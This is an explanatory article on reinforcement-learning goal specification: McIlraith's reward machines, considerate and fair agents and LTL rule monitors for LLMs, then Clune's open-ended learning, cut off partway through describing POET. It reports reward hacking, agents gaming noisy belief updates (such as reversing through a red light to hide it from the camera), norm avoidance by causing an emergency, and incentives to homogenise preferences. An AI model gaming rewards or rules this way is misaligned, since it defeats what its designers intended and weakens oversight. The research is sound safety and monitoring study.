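# Sheila McIlraith and Jeff Clune of the Vector Institute on AI goals and open-ended learning

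## How an AI agent is given a goal, and how reward machines write it down

Sheila McIlraith and Jeff Clune are computer scientists in Canada who study AI agents, programs that choose actions in pursuit of a goal. McIlraith is a professor at the University of Toronto, and Clune is at the University of British Columbia in Vancouver. Both are faculty members of the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto, and hold Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, research posts under a national programme of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research.

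McIlraith's Vector post dates from September 2019, according to her curriculum vitae. She took her doctorate at Toronto in 1997, spent about six years at Stanford and returned to Toronto in 2003. The Vector Institute's *Sheila McIlraith* page lists her field as sequential decision making, with a focus on "human-compatible AI". She is also an associate director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society. Clune was a research manager at OpenAI and a founding member of Uber AI Labs, according to the Vector Institute's *Jeff Clune* page, which lists robotics, open-endedness and existential risk among his interests.

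McIlraith and Clune are both affiliated with the Vector Institute, but they do not run a joint project. Their Vector pages list one publication in common, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 article in *Science* with 25 authors. Their research is quite different. McIlraith's group writes an agent's goal in a formal language so that people can inspect it and software can use it. Clune works on open-ended search, a process meant to keep producing new and interesting results with no fixed end goal.

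### Goals as rewards

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The reward function is the rule that determines this number, and it defines the agent's goal. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. Training adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards usually counting for less. Under a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a reward one step away counts 0.9 times as much as the same reward now. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected discounted total reward.

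Standard methods assume that the reward depends only on the current state and action, a condition called the Markov property. Many ordinary goals don't meet this condition. If the task is to bring coffee to an office, the reward for entering the office depends on whether the agent visited the coffee machine earlier, which can't be determined from its current position. A reward that depends on past events in this way is called non-Markovian.

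Designers also get reward functions wrong. Reward hacking is when an agent scores well on the stated objective in a way the designers did not intend. If a designer gave an agent one point each time it arrived at the office with a cup in hand, the agent could collect points all day by stepping out and back in with the same cup.

One way to state a goal that depends on past events is linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about order in time, such as "never enter the office until you have coffee". It combines simple true-or-false properties with operators like "always" and "until". Researchers were already rewarding agents for satisfying LTL formulas before McIlraith's group introduced reward machines in 2018. Formulas in some variants of LTL can be translated automatically into reward machines.

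### What a reward machine is

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that takes events as input and outputs reward according to how far a task has progressed. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) give the fullest account in *Reward Machines*, which the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in 2022 and which won a best-paper prize in 2023. McIlraith is the senior author. The paper starts from the observation that somebody has to program every reward function, yet the agent normally sees only the numbers it outputs. A reward machine also shows the agent how the function is structured.

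In its simple form, a reward machine over a set P of named events consists of:

- a finite set of states, U
- a start state, u₀
- a set of terminal states, F, which end the task
- a transition function, δᵤ, which takes the current machine state and the events now true, and returns the next machine state
- a reward function, δᵣ, which takes the same two inputs and returns a number

A separate labelling function, L, connects the machine to the world by mapping each step the agent takes (state, action, next state) to the events in P that are true. In the general form of the machine, each state returns a reward function instead of a number, which lets a designer add, for example, a running penalty for using too much force.

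The paper's standard example is a robot on a grid of office rooms that must fetch coffee and deliver it to the office without breaking any decorations. The reward machine starts in a "no coffee" state and stays there until something relevant happens. If the labelling function outputs "coffee", the machine moves to a "has coffee" state and gives no reward. If the function then outputs "office" and no decoration has been broken, the machine gives a reward of 1 and the task ends. Breaking a decoration in either state ends the task with a reward of 0.

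Adding the machine's state to what the agent observes makes the reward Markovian again. The robot's position alone doesn't determine whether entering the office should earn 1 or 0, because that depends on whether the robot has coffee, which the machine's state records. Given the position, the machine state and the robot's move, the labelling function determines the events, and these determine both the reward and the next machine state. The agent can therefore learn with any standard algorithm over pairs of environment state and machine state. The pairs make the problem larger. An office of 108 cells has 216 of them, because the reward machine for the coffee task has two working states.

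A reward machine can describe a task if a finite set of states can summarise the relevant history. This includes tasks with sequences, loops, subtasks that can be done in either order, and prohibitions, but not tasks whose reward depends on an unlimited count.

### Three ways to exploit the machine

The paper's baseline is ordinary Q-learning over the enlarged set of situations. Q-learning keeps a table of estimates of the discounted future reward for each action in each situation, and corrects the relevant entry after every step. Toro Icarte and colleagues propose three methods that, unlike the baseline, use the fact that the machine's structure is visible.

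Counterfactual experience relearns each step as if the reward machine had been in each of its other states. Suppose the robot wanders into the office without coffee. The baseline learns only that this is a poor way to get coffee. The new method also uses the machine to work out that the same step from the state "has coffee" would have given a reward of 1 and ended the task, and it updates that table entry too. When the robot first finds coffee, its table therefore already contains some information about the way to the office. This substitution is valid because the machine's state does not affect how the robot moves, so the counterfactual experiences still follow the environment's true probabilities. The method therefore keeps Q-learning's guarantee of converging to an optimal policy when it uses a table and tries every action in every situation infinitely often, but this guarantee does not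 extend to neural networks.

Automated reward shaping adds a small reward to every step so that the agent gets feedback before it earns its first reward from the task. In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues proved that the set of optimal policies stays the same if the added reward is γΦ(next) − Φ(current), where γ is the discount factor and Φ is a number, called a potential, assigned to each state. The paper computes the potentials from the reward machine alone, by assuming that the agent can make any event happen at will. With γ = 0.9, the best obtainable value, v*, is 1 in "has coffee", because delivery can come next. It is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 in "no coffee" and 0 at the end of the task. The paper sets Φ = −v*, which gives potentials of −1, −0.9 and 0.

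| Step | Calculation | Added reward |
|---|---|---|
| Moving about without coffee | 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Picking up the coffee | 0.9 × (−1) + 0.9 | 0 |
| Moving about with coffee | 0.9 × (−1) + 1 | 0.1 |
| Delivering it | 0.9 × 0 + 1 | 1 (on top of the task's own 1) |
| Breaking a decoration without coffee | 0.9 × 0 + 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Breaking a decoration with coffee | 0.9 × 0 + 1 | 1 |

Some of these figures look perverse. Picking up the coffee earns nothing extra at that moment and only raises the extra reward for later steps from 0.09 to 0.1. Breaking a decoration earns a bonus because the theorem requires all terminal states, good or bad, to have the same potential, which the paper acknowledges as a drawback. The ranking of policies is still the same as without shaping, because the discounted additions over a whole episode always sum to 0.9, the starting potential with its sign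 reversed. A robot that breaks a decoration on its first step collects 0.9. So does one that idles forever, since 0.09 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 0.9. A robot that completed the whole task in two steps would collect 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. However, a learner in its first episodes could still pursue the wrong bonus.

The hierarchical method divides the task into subtasks, one for each move between machine states, and learns a small policy for each. A higher-level policy chooses which subtask to attempt next. Because each small policy earns a bonus for reaching its target state as soon as possible, the method isn't guaranteed to find the best overall policy. When told to get coffee, the robot goes to the nearest coffee machine, even if using one slightly further away would make the whole trip to the office shorter. The method can settle permanently on such a policy.

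### What the experiments found

The team tested the methods in four settings. On the office grid, with four tasks and 60 independent runs, counterfactual experience quickly reached optimal behaviour on all tasks. The hierarchical method was faster at first but then stayed below the optimum. The methods differed more in a grid world modelled on the game Minecraft, with ten tasks such as making a bridge from wood and iron, where rewards are so rare that plain Q-learning barely improved. In the third setting, the agent had to touch moving coloured balls in a box in a given order. Because positions and speeds vary continuously, the team used neural networks instead of a table, and counterfactual experience again did best. Shaping had helped Q-learning and counterfactual experience on the grids, but it did not help here.

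The fourth setting, a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, shows most clearly which tasks suit each method. In one task, the robot ran back and forth between two points and earned a reward of 1,000 per lap. By the end of training, it completed about nine laps per episode with counterfactual experience and about six with the hierarchical method, because the hierarchical method had it run at full speed into each turning point and overshoot. The baseline did no better than random after 30 million steps, which took more than three days of computing. In the other task, the robot had to reach a distant point past a row of markers. Rushing to each marker in turn had no drawback there, and the hierarchical method performed best.

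The agents needed less experience but more computing time. Learning all ten ball tasks together took about 3 hours with the baseline, 23 with counterfactual experience and 37 with the hierarchical method, though much of the extra work can run in parallel.

### Learning the machine from experience

All of these experiments assume that a person has supplied a correct machine and a labelling function that never errs. In *Learning Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2021) dropped the assumption that a person supplies the machine. The work began as a 2019 conference paper, and the journal version appeared in 2023. Their agent also sees only part of its environment. In the main example, three rooms open off a hallway, and the agent sees only the room it is in. Pressing a button in one room makes a cookie appear at random in one of the other two, and eating the cookie gives a reward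 of 1. In the empty hallway, the right move depends on what the agent did and saw earlier, so it needs a memory, and the machine's state can serve as one.

To learn a reward machine, the team searched for the one whose state best predicts what the agent will observe next. Predicting the reward alone isn't enough, because a one-state machine that gives a reward of 1 per cookie does this perfectly but stores nothing about what the agent has seen. Ranking candidates by the best policy each one supports would mean training a policy for every candidate. By the team's measure, the ideal machine for the cookie task has four states: no cookie, a cookie in an unknown room, a cookie in the green room, and a cookie in the blue room. Agents that learned such machines outperformed several deep-learning agents with recurrent networks (networks that carry information from one step to the next) in all three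 test environments.

Counterfactual learning is less safe here. An agent that sees a cookie in the green room cannot be in the "no cookie" state, so copying that experience to every state biases the estimates. The team discards experiences that the learned machine rules out, but says this only partly solves the problem.

### When the labels are wrong

The second assumption is harder to give up. Outside a simulator, the labelling function is a camera, a sensor or a trained classifier, and it makes mistakes. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), also from McIlraith's group, compares three ways for an agent to track the machine's state when the labels may be wrong. The naive way treats each label as correct. Independent belief updating keeps a probability for each machine state and revises it at every step. Temporal dependency modelling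 trains a network to estimate the machine's state from the whole history.

Independent updating is seriously flawed because it treats repeated looks at the same thing as separate pieces of evidence. The paper illustrates this with a mining robot that cannot tell gold from pyrite. The robot gives a certain cell a 0.3 chance of holding gold, so after it digs there once, its belief that it has gold is 0.3. A second dig in the same cell raises the belief to 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, and ten digs raise it to 0.97, though nothing in the ground has changed. Trained agents did dig at one cell over and over. In a kitchen-cleaning task, agents with the same method often stayed in the foyer while their belief that the chores were done slowly rose. Naive agents in a driving task learned to reverse through a red light, which kept it out of view of their forward-facing camera.

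In every environment, temporal dependency modelling performed almost as well as an agent with perfect labels. But in all but the toy mining problem, Li and colleagues trained its networks on 2,000 episodes per environment, labelled with the true machine states. Each network works for only one reward machine, and the agent still receives true rewards during training. A robot in a real kitchen would not automatically have these labels or rewards.

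Other groups have worked on related problems. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, an extended version of a 2022 conference paper, handle noisy rewards but assume reliable labels. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, learn the reward machine itself from noisy labels. In most of their tests, only the sensor for the first required event was noisy. When that sensor was right 80% of the time, their agents still matched agents with a perfect handmade machine on the simpler office tasks. At the same accuracy, agents learned to visit up to three places in sequence, but their performance fell at four and collapsed at five, because error-free examples of success become exponentially rarer as tasks get longer.

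Parac and colleagues track the machine's state by independent updating, the same method that failed with the mining robot. Much of their evidence comes from simulated sensors with a fixed error rate. When they used trained classifiers instead, whose mistakes probably recur in the same places, even the agent with the handmade machine fell short of the optimum. I would not use the 80% results to predict performance with real cameras.

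Three further projects try to avoid the need for a handmade labelling function. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025), from McIlraith's group, train a classifier for the named events on a small labelled dataset. The agent then learns from any reward machine built from those events, using the classifier to compute its own rewards. When scored on the true meaning of the tasks, it did better than agents trained to match whole instructions to behaviour, including on tasks absent from the dataset. But the agent is optimising for the classifier's output, so any event the classifier wrongly detects creates an opportunity for reward hacking. In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Krug and Neider (2026) do without a labelling function by putting formulas over the raw observations directly on the machine's transitions, and they match the results of existing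 methods. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) addresses the case in which both the machine and the labels are unknown, which the 2022 journal paper had listed as an open problem.

### Tasks that need counting or nesting

A finite set of states cannot store an unlimited count or an arbitrarily long path. In *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Varricchione, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues add a stack, a memory that lets the machine add and remove symbols at the top. In one maze task, the agent must find a treasure and leave by retracing its route. The machine adds each move to the stack on the way in and removes one for each opposite move on the way out.

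If a policy reads the entire stack, the number of situations it faces can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. In the maze, the top symbol is enough because it determines the next step back. With four directions, reading only that symbol multiplies the number of situations by at most five. Agents that saw only the top symbol learned mazes of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 cells, while agents that saw the full stack learned only the smallest. Counting reward automata, an alternative design that uses numerical counters, can express more tasks than a single stack can. In the maze, however, they had to encode the route as one enormous number, and the better of the two counter-based agents learned only the 5 × 5 grid. Varricchione and colleagues recommend choosing between the designs case by case.

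### A precise goal can still be the wrong one

None of these extensions ensures that the reward machine describes what its designer wants. The coffee robot avoids the decorations because someone included "decoration broken" in the list of events. Without that event, a robot that walks through every decoration on the shortest route would be optimal, and all the guarantees would still hold. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that a designer may forget to penalise some unwanted change, that the agent may find unintended ways to collect reward, and that reward machines in general do not solve either problem. A person can read and check the goal before training starts, but they still have to notice that an event is missing.

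## Agents that take account of other people, fairness and rules

A side effect is a change an agent makes to the world that its stated goal neither required nor penalised. To prevent side effects, the coffee robot's designer has to remember to list the decorations as things to protect. A real office also has carpets, pets and colleagues who need the coffee machine next, and nobody can list everything worth protecting. To address this, McIlraith's group has built an estimate of other people's interests into some agents' rewards. In other work, the group uses a separate program to check an AI system's behaviour against written rules.

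### Rewarding an agent for what it leaves to others

Several earlier methods penalised an agent for reducing its own future options. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) reviewed penalties on an agent's impact and found important problems unsolved. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, preprint 2021, conference paper 2022) looked at other people's prospects instead, since breaking a vase matters because somebody wanted it whole.

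In the basic set-up, the agent finishes its task, and other people then act in the world it has left. A value function, V, gives the total reward someone can expect to collect from a given state onwards. The agent doesn't need to know who will come next or what they will want. It has a set of possible value functions and a probability, P(V), for each. Its new reward is:

- α₁ · r(s, a, s′) for a step that does not end the task
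- α₁ · r(s, a, s′) + γ · α₂ · F(s′) for the step that ends it

Here r is the original reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′, γ is the discount factor, and F scores how good the final state is for everyone else. The weights α₁ and α₂, which the paper calls caring coefficients, set how much the agent's own task and other people's prospects count, respectively.

Suppose one route earns the agent 10 points and leaves others able to earn 2, while another earns it 9 and leaves them able to earn 8. With α₁ = 1 and no discounting, the totals are 10 + 2α₂ and 9 + 8α₂, so the agent takes the second route if α₂ is above 1/6. Below that weight, it takes the first route, gaining one extra point but leaving the others able to earn six fewer.

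The paper proposes three versions of F. It illustrates their differences with a toy scenario in which an agent decides where to leave a shared doll.

| Version | F(s′) | Where the agent leaves the doll |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Σ P(V) · V(s′) | Close to most of the others |
| Worst case | The lowest V(s′) with a non-zero probability | Where the furthest agent has the shortest walk |
| No reward for improvement | Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀)) | Where it was, because moving it would set one agent back |

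The last version compares the final state with the starting state, s₀, and gives no credit for improvements. If each value function belongs to one person, a benefit to one can't offset harm to another, although a large enough gain for the agent itself still can. Another variant rewards the agent for leaving other agents able to start tasks they may want to do. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) similarly defines harm by the effect on other agents' ability to act, but for agents that plan with a known model of the world.

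Alamdari and colleagues tested their rewards in small grid worlds. In one experiment, two agents each had to build a box, and they shared the only key to the factory. They acted at the same time, so the first agent's reward included a share of the other's reward at every step.

| Weight on the other agent | What the first agent learned | First agent's total | Second agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|
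| Below 1/90 | To leave with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | To return the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | To let the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

The agent loses one point by returning the key but saves the other agent 90, so even a tiny weight is enough to make it do so. A weight above 1 only shifts the loss from one agent to the other. When the agents took turns instead, high weights made the first one carry extra wood and tools to the factory, although the next agent could have fetched them at an equal or smaller loss.

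Choosing the weights is harder when people's losses are on different scales. In another of the paper's examples, someone loses 20 points whenever anybody walks through her garden, and the agent loses 50 if it builds a fence. With a weight of 1 on her, the agent walks around the garden but doesn't build the fence. With a weight of 10, it builds the fence, and a third agent also has to take the longer path. But if she had reported a loss of 200, a weight of 1 could have been enough to get the fence built. The paper acknowledges that it offers no general way to put different people's rewards on one scale, and that a designer could also set the weights to hurt someone.

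Whoever sets the weights in the reward formula decides whose welfare counts. A later restatement, *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024), offers alternatives such as giving more weight to whoever is worst off, but somebody still has to choose among them. Two 2026 papers raise problems that can't be solved within the reward formula. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* distinguishes a system's shareholders from its stakeholders, the people it affects, and predicts that the most serious failures will occur where the two groups differ. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* argues that a formula for combining values also needs social conditions that make its use legitimate.

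The agent also needs the value functions. *Be Considerate* suggests getting them through observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but doesn't explain how to get realistic value functions. An agent with a wrong estimate could do harm while scoring well on consideration. The formula can also give an agent a reason never to finish, because the penalty for a bad final state applies only at the end. The paper proves that this can't happen if there is no discounting, every step is penalized and the agent can always reach an end state.

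### Side effects on what people believe

An agent can harm people by changing what they know or believe, because people act on their beliefs. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) use that term for side effects on knowledge or belief. If someone secretly eats the cake in your fridge, you falsely believe there is cake for dinner. If someone changes your password, you lose knowledge you need. True beliefs can also do harm. For example, a virtual assistant correctly tells Bob that the mall is open, and he goes there and catches a disease he didn't know was spreading. In a talk with the same title, McIlraith (2023) argued that such effects may be more dangerous than physical ones, because nobody can inspect another person's beliefs to see what has gone wrong.

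The method keeps the considerate reward but changes the value function. A person who can't see everything chooses actions based on what they have observed, h, but the results depend on the true state, s. The robot therefore uses V(h, s) instead of V(s).

In the experiments, a robot cooked in a simulated kitchen and a person came in afterwards. The person couldn't see into closed cupboards and hadn't seen what the robot did. Klassen and colleagues compared a robot using their method with one that had only its original reward and with a considerate robot that assumed the person could see everything. The table gives the reward the person lost because of the robot's behaviour.

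| Situation | New method | Original reward | Assumes full visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person needs the dishes | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Person needs the utensils | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Person needs the dishes and checks only one cupboard | 0 | Cannot finish | 0 |
| Robot's path crosses a wet-floor sign | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Open cupboard shows expired food | 0 | 8 | 8 |

With the new method, the robot put everything back where the person would look for it, at a cost of 4 to itself. It walked around the sign instead of knocking it over. It also closed the cupboard, so the person never found the food and didn't get sick.

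In the cupboard result, the robot protects the person by keeping them ignorant, which is less reassuring than it looks. The robot is penalised for the person's false belief only if that belief lowers the person's expected reward, and the researchers acknowledge that their method cannot penalise deception directly. They also wrote the person's possible policies by hand, so the robot never had to work out what a real person believed.

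### Fairness needs a memory

In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) argue that fairness is often non-Markovian, since the current state may not show who has had to wait. In their example, two countries each receive 40,000 vaccine doses over four months. Under one plan, country A gets all its doses in the first two months and country B gets all its doses in the last two. Under the other, each country gets 10,000 a month. The plans look equally fair if judged only at the end, although people in B wait two months under the first.

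Their definition of fairness has three parts. A status function records how well each person has done so far, an aggregation function turns these records into a score, and a filter specifies when to check fairness. The check can happen once at the end, at regular intervals, at every step or after a particular event, such as the delivery of another million doses.

The paper solves this the way reward machines do, by adding a memory to the agent's state, such as a count of what each person has received. It proves that a finite memory is enough exactly when a finite-state machine can compute everyone's status. A finite memory can't hold an unlimited count, which is also a limit of reward machines, but real runs usually end before that matters.

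The paper's algorithm, FairQCM, applies the counterfactual experience method from reward machines to this memory. An agent that serves a customer when the counts are 3 and 1 can also learn how valuable the same action would have been if the counts had been 4 and 3.

In the main test, a shop bakes 100 doughnuts, one at a time, for five customers who are each at the counter 80% of the time. A doughnut for an absent customer goes to waste. The score is the sum of ln(doughnuts + 1) for each customer, which favours equal shares. For example, with two customers and four doughnuts, a 2–2 split scores 2.20 and a 4–0 split scores 1.61. FairQCM scored higher than agents with other kinds of memory, although an agent with a recurrent network learned more quickly not to waste doughnuts.

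In the second test, a bank lent to four people in two groups, with starting repayment probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9. The fairness score penalised any difference between the groups' loan totals. All the methods reached the bank's 10% profit target, and FairQCM kept the totals closest.

Equal loan totals are a questionable goal, though. In this simulation, repaying raises a borrower's credit score by 0.1 and defaulting lowers it by 0.1. The score is also the probability of repayment, so a borrower with a score of 0.4 loses an average of 0.02 per loan. A bank could therefore equalize its totals by making loans that leave borrowers worse off. The paper leaves the choice of a suitable measure to experts in each field.

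A memory that covers the whole past also grows with time. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) keeps it bounded by giving older events less weight. The agent therefore gradually forgets old unfairness, which may be more acceptable when it is distributing doughnuts than when it is distributing vaccines.

*Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) applies the same framework to people with conflicting values. An assistant that books dinners for five friends can please different friends on different nights when it can't please them all at once. The paper suggests counting, after every ten dinners, how often each friend has had their preferred food, and multiplying all the counts together. If one friend has had no turn in the first ten dinners, the product stays at zero whatever the assistant does later. The doughnut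 score avoids this by adding 1 to each count.

This position paper reports no experiments. It points out that preferences change, and that an AI system might have an incentive to make people's preferences more alike, since similar preferences would be easier to satisfy. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) adds that people also judge such a system by different standards, and leaves that problem open.

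### From a written rule to a formula

Many requirements already exist as rules, such as a bank's limit on transactions without human approval. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, check whether large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, follow such rules. Their method needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so a company can use it on a model bought from someone else. They cite a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's false statements.

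The first step is to translate the rule into linear temporal logic (LTL). "Do not ship until payment is confirmed" becomes ¬ship U paid, where ¬ means "not" and U means "until". This translation can change the rule's meaning, because in standard LTL the formula also requires payment to arrive at some point, so an order the customer abandons would never satisfy it. Allowing abandoned orders requires adding the alternative "never ship".

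The method also needs a labelling function. A model's output is ordinary text, so the researchers gave another LLM the text and the list of events and asked it which events applied.

A procedure called progression then updates the formula. After each step, it replaces the formula with whatever the rest of the conversation must satisfy. It uses these replacements:

- A named event becomes True if it is happening now and False otherwise.
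- "Always φ" (□φ) becomes "φ's update, and always φ".
- "Eventually φ" (◇φ) becomes "φ's update, or eventually φ".
- "φ until ψ" becomes "ψ's update, or both φ's update and φ until ψ".

For the rule that the company must eventually pay every invoice, □(invoice → ◇pay), this gives:

| Event at this step | Formula that remains |
|---|---|
| None | □(invoice → ◇pay) |
| Invoice arrives | ◇pay and □(invoice → ◇pay) |
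| None | ◇pay and □(invoice → ◇pay) |
| Payment | □(invoice → ◇pay) |

If the remaining formula is False, the system has violated the rule. If the formula is True, the system has satisfied the rule. Otherwise, the outcome is undecided. Shipping before payment makes the shipping rule False at once. The invoice rule can never become False, because payment could always come later. A company that wants an alarm about late payment has to include a deadline in the rule. One rule in the paper's tests has such a deadline, requiring an agent to cut something within four steps of picking up a knife.

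The paper proves that the monitor never gives a wrong "violated" or "satisfied" verdict if every label is correct. The monitor can occasionally leave a verdict open even though it is already logically determined. It records the steps that changed the formula, so a person can see what caused a violation. One version restarts the formula after each verdict to count repeated violations.

The same monitor has four uses:

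| Use | When it runs | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Offline audit | Afterwards, on a saved log | Gives a verdict for every step |
| Runtime monitoring | While the system operates | Gives a verdict after each new output |
| Prediction | Before the next output | Samples possible continuations and estimates the chance of a violation |
| Intervention | When the predicted risk passes a threshold | Changes the model's input or replaces its output |

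### How well the monitor worked

The audit test used logs from LLM agents in three text-based environments. In one, the agents delivered 20 packages by truck under 27 rules. In the others, they cooked a meal or used a thermometer under four or five rules. The researchers compared their monitor with LLMs that judged the logs directly. These judges got the rules in English, sometimes with examples and sometimes also with perfect labels for every event. Six models, from the small Qwen 2.5 7B to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, served as judges and labellers.

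Over 40 runs, the monitor had the highest F1 score in all three environments. The F1 score combines the share of reported findings that are correct with the share of true findings that are reported. Even with a small labelling model, the monitor scored higher than the largest judges. Perfect labels did not reliably help the judges, so they seem to have had trouble with order and timing as well as with recognising events.

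The correct answers came from running the same monitor with perfect labels. The test therefore measures how much wrong labels reduce accuracy, but not whether the formulas capture the English rules. For cooking and the thermometer task, the researchers translated the rules by hand, so a judge that reasonably interpreted a sentence differently would score lower.

Label accuracy was 98–99% in the thermometer task and 87–99% in cooking, but only 77–79% with the trucks. The proof that verdicts are correct doesn't apply at any of these levels. At 98%, if errors were independent, a rule that depended on one event over 50 steps would be checked against at least one wrong label about 64% of the time. Restarting the formula limits the damage but can't remove a false alarm. I'd treat a violation report only as a reason to check the log.

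Another experiment tested whether the judges could track the order of events in made-up logs of coloured shapes and animals. The models had to decide whether event B ever followed event A. Smaller models began to fail when the events were about 10 steps apart and were close to guessing at longer gaps, which went up to 1,000 steps. Frontier models handled this rule well, but on a rule with 16 possible sequences they got worse as the gap grew. More rules or more events per step also reduced accuracy, and no wording of the rules reliably helped. The models the paper lists date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may judge long logs better, especially if they can write and run a program to check them.

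The monitor made predictions three steps ahead. When it predicted a violation, it intervened in one of three ways: it chose the best of five new outputs, added a reminder of the threatened rule to the prompt, or took an output from a copy of the model instructed only to follow the rules. For every model in every environment, at least one of these methods reduced violations without a significant loss in task performance. The best method varied, so a company would need to test them on its own system. The researchers deliberately left out models so strong that they rarely broke the rules, so the results don't show how much those models would benefit.

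Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that whoever writes the formulas for a monitor's rules decides whose interests to protect, that some social concepts can't be expressed as formulas, and that a monitor could enforce malicious rules just as well.

### Rules with exceptions

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Luxembourg, makes the rules part of training. Advisers representing stakeholders such as the user, the manufacturer and the law exchange arguments about whether a norm applies in the current situation. A learning agent then gets feedback on its compliance. Another algorithm extracts from data the reasons behind the advisers' decisions, so people don't have to write them all by hand.

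This design suits norms with many exceptions, which someone writing LTL rules would have to anticipate one by one. The monitor's advantages are that it works on a finished model and leaves a formula that people can inspect. Alcaraz also describes a problem called norm avoidance, in which an agent games the norms much as it might game a reward. For example, if a speed limit doesn't apply in emergencies, an agent that needs to arrive quickly could benefit from causing one, and the same would be true if the rule and its exception were written in LTL.

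### Purposeful theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to oneself and others. McIlraith is a 2025 Senior Fellow of AI2050, a programme of the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. Her project aims to give AI "purposeful" theory of mind, in which an agent would also consider how its actions affect other people's welfare and agency, and would have an incentive to act accordingly. Agents would have to infer beliefs and goals, which the researchers wrote by hand for the kitchen robot.

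## Open-ended learning and algorithms that build AI

McIlraith's methods start from a goal or rule that somebody has written down. Clune argues that for the most ambitious problems, a fixed goal can stop a search from succeeding. He works on algorithms that invent their own problems and keep an archive of past solutions from which the search can branch.

### Why a fixed goal can mislead a search

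In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) describes two ways a goal can fail as a guide. It may give no signal. Nobody could breed intelligence from bacteria by selecting for IQ scores, because every bacterium would score zero. A goal can also be deceptive, meaning that steps that raise the score lead to a dead end. Rewarding engineers for heating food a little faster each year would not have produced the microwave oven, which came out of radar research. Clune accepts that direct optimisation can work when the goal is close to what the learner can already do.

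One response is novelty search, developed by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley. It rewards any behaviour that differs from those already stored in an archive, whether or not it brings the agent closer to the goal. Novelty search solved some mazes that goal-driven search could not, but it doesn't reward an agent for doing anything well.

Quality-diversity algorithms, which Clune helped develop, search for many different solutions that are each good of their kind. To design a walking robot, for example, a researcher might divide all possible bodies into a grid by height and weight. The algorithm stores the fastest robot found so far in each cell. It picks a stored robot, changes it at random and measures the result. If the new robot is faster than the one stored in the cell for its height and weight, it replaces that robot, even if its parent came from a different cell. A design that has stopped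 improving as a tall robot can therefore still lead to a better short one. Clune and colleagues used this approach to build a robot that adapts to serious damage in one or two minutes. However, a person still has to decide how to judge solutions, in this case by speed, and which differences between them matter, in this case height and weight.

### The AI-GA proposal

Clune's 2019 essay applies this thinking to AI itself. Most researchers, he wrote, were following a "manual" path, inventing the components of intelligence one by one and leaving the job of combining them for later. He proposed working on an AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA), which itself learns to produce general AI. It has three "pillars":

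- **Learned architectures.** An algorithm searches for the structure of the neural network.
- **Learned learning algorithms.** Training across many tasks produces a network that is good at learning new ones.
- **Generated environments.** An algorithm creates the training tasks, including their reward functions, and chooses their order.

Clune considered the third pillar the hardest and the least studied.

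Clune gave several reasons why this path might be the fastest. In computer vision, researchers spent decades designing features by hand, but from about 2012 fully learned systems overtook them. He expected the same to happen to the design of learning systems. An AI-GA could also make direct use of cheaper computing power, and small teams could start at once, whereas combining dozens or hundreds of hand-built components might take an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme. Finally, evolution has already produced general intelligence from a simple algorithm.

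Evolution shows that such a process can work, but it took billions of years and a whole planet. Clune acknowledged that an AI-GA might need more computation than would be available in time. He thought the AI-GA path was more likely to produce general AI first, but he was highly uncertain.

Clune's forecast is hard to evaluate. People designed the basic architecture and training methods of today's leading models, which fits the manual path, but the models learn most of their abilities from data. Clune wrote that if a few simple building blocks turned out to be enough, this would vindicate the AI-GA approach. By that standard, almost any success of large-scale learning could count in its favour.

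### POET: inventing problems and solving them

Wang, Lehman and colleagues described an early attempt at the third pillar in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019). They tested POET on a simulated two-legged walker that crosses obstacle courses. A few numbers describe each course, including the width of its gaps, the height of its stumps and the roughness of the ground. Each course has its own agent, a small neural network that controls the walker. The agent earns reward for moving forward and loses 100 points if the walker falls. It solves the course by reaching the end with a score of at least 230.

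POET starts with flat ground and an untrained agent, then repeats three operations:

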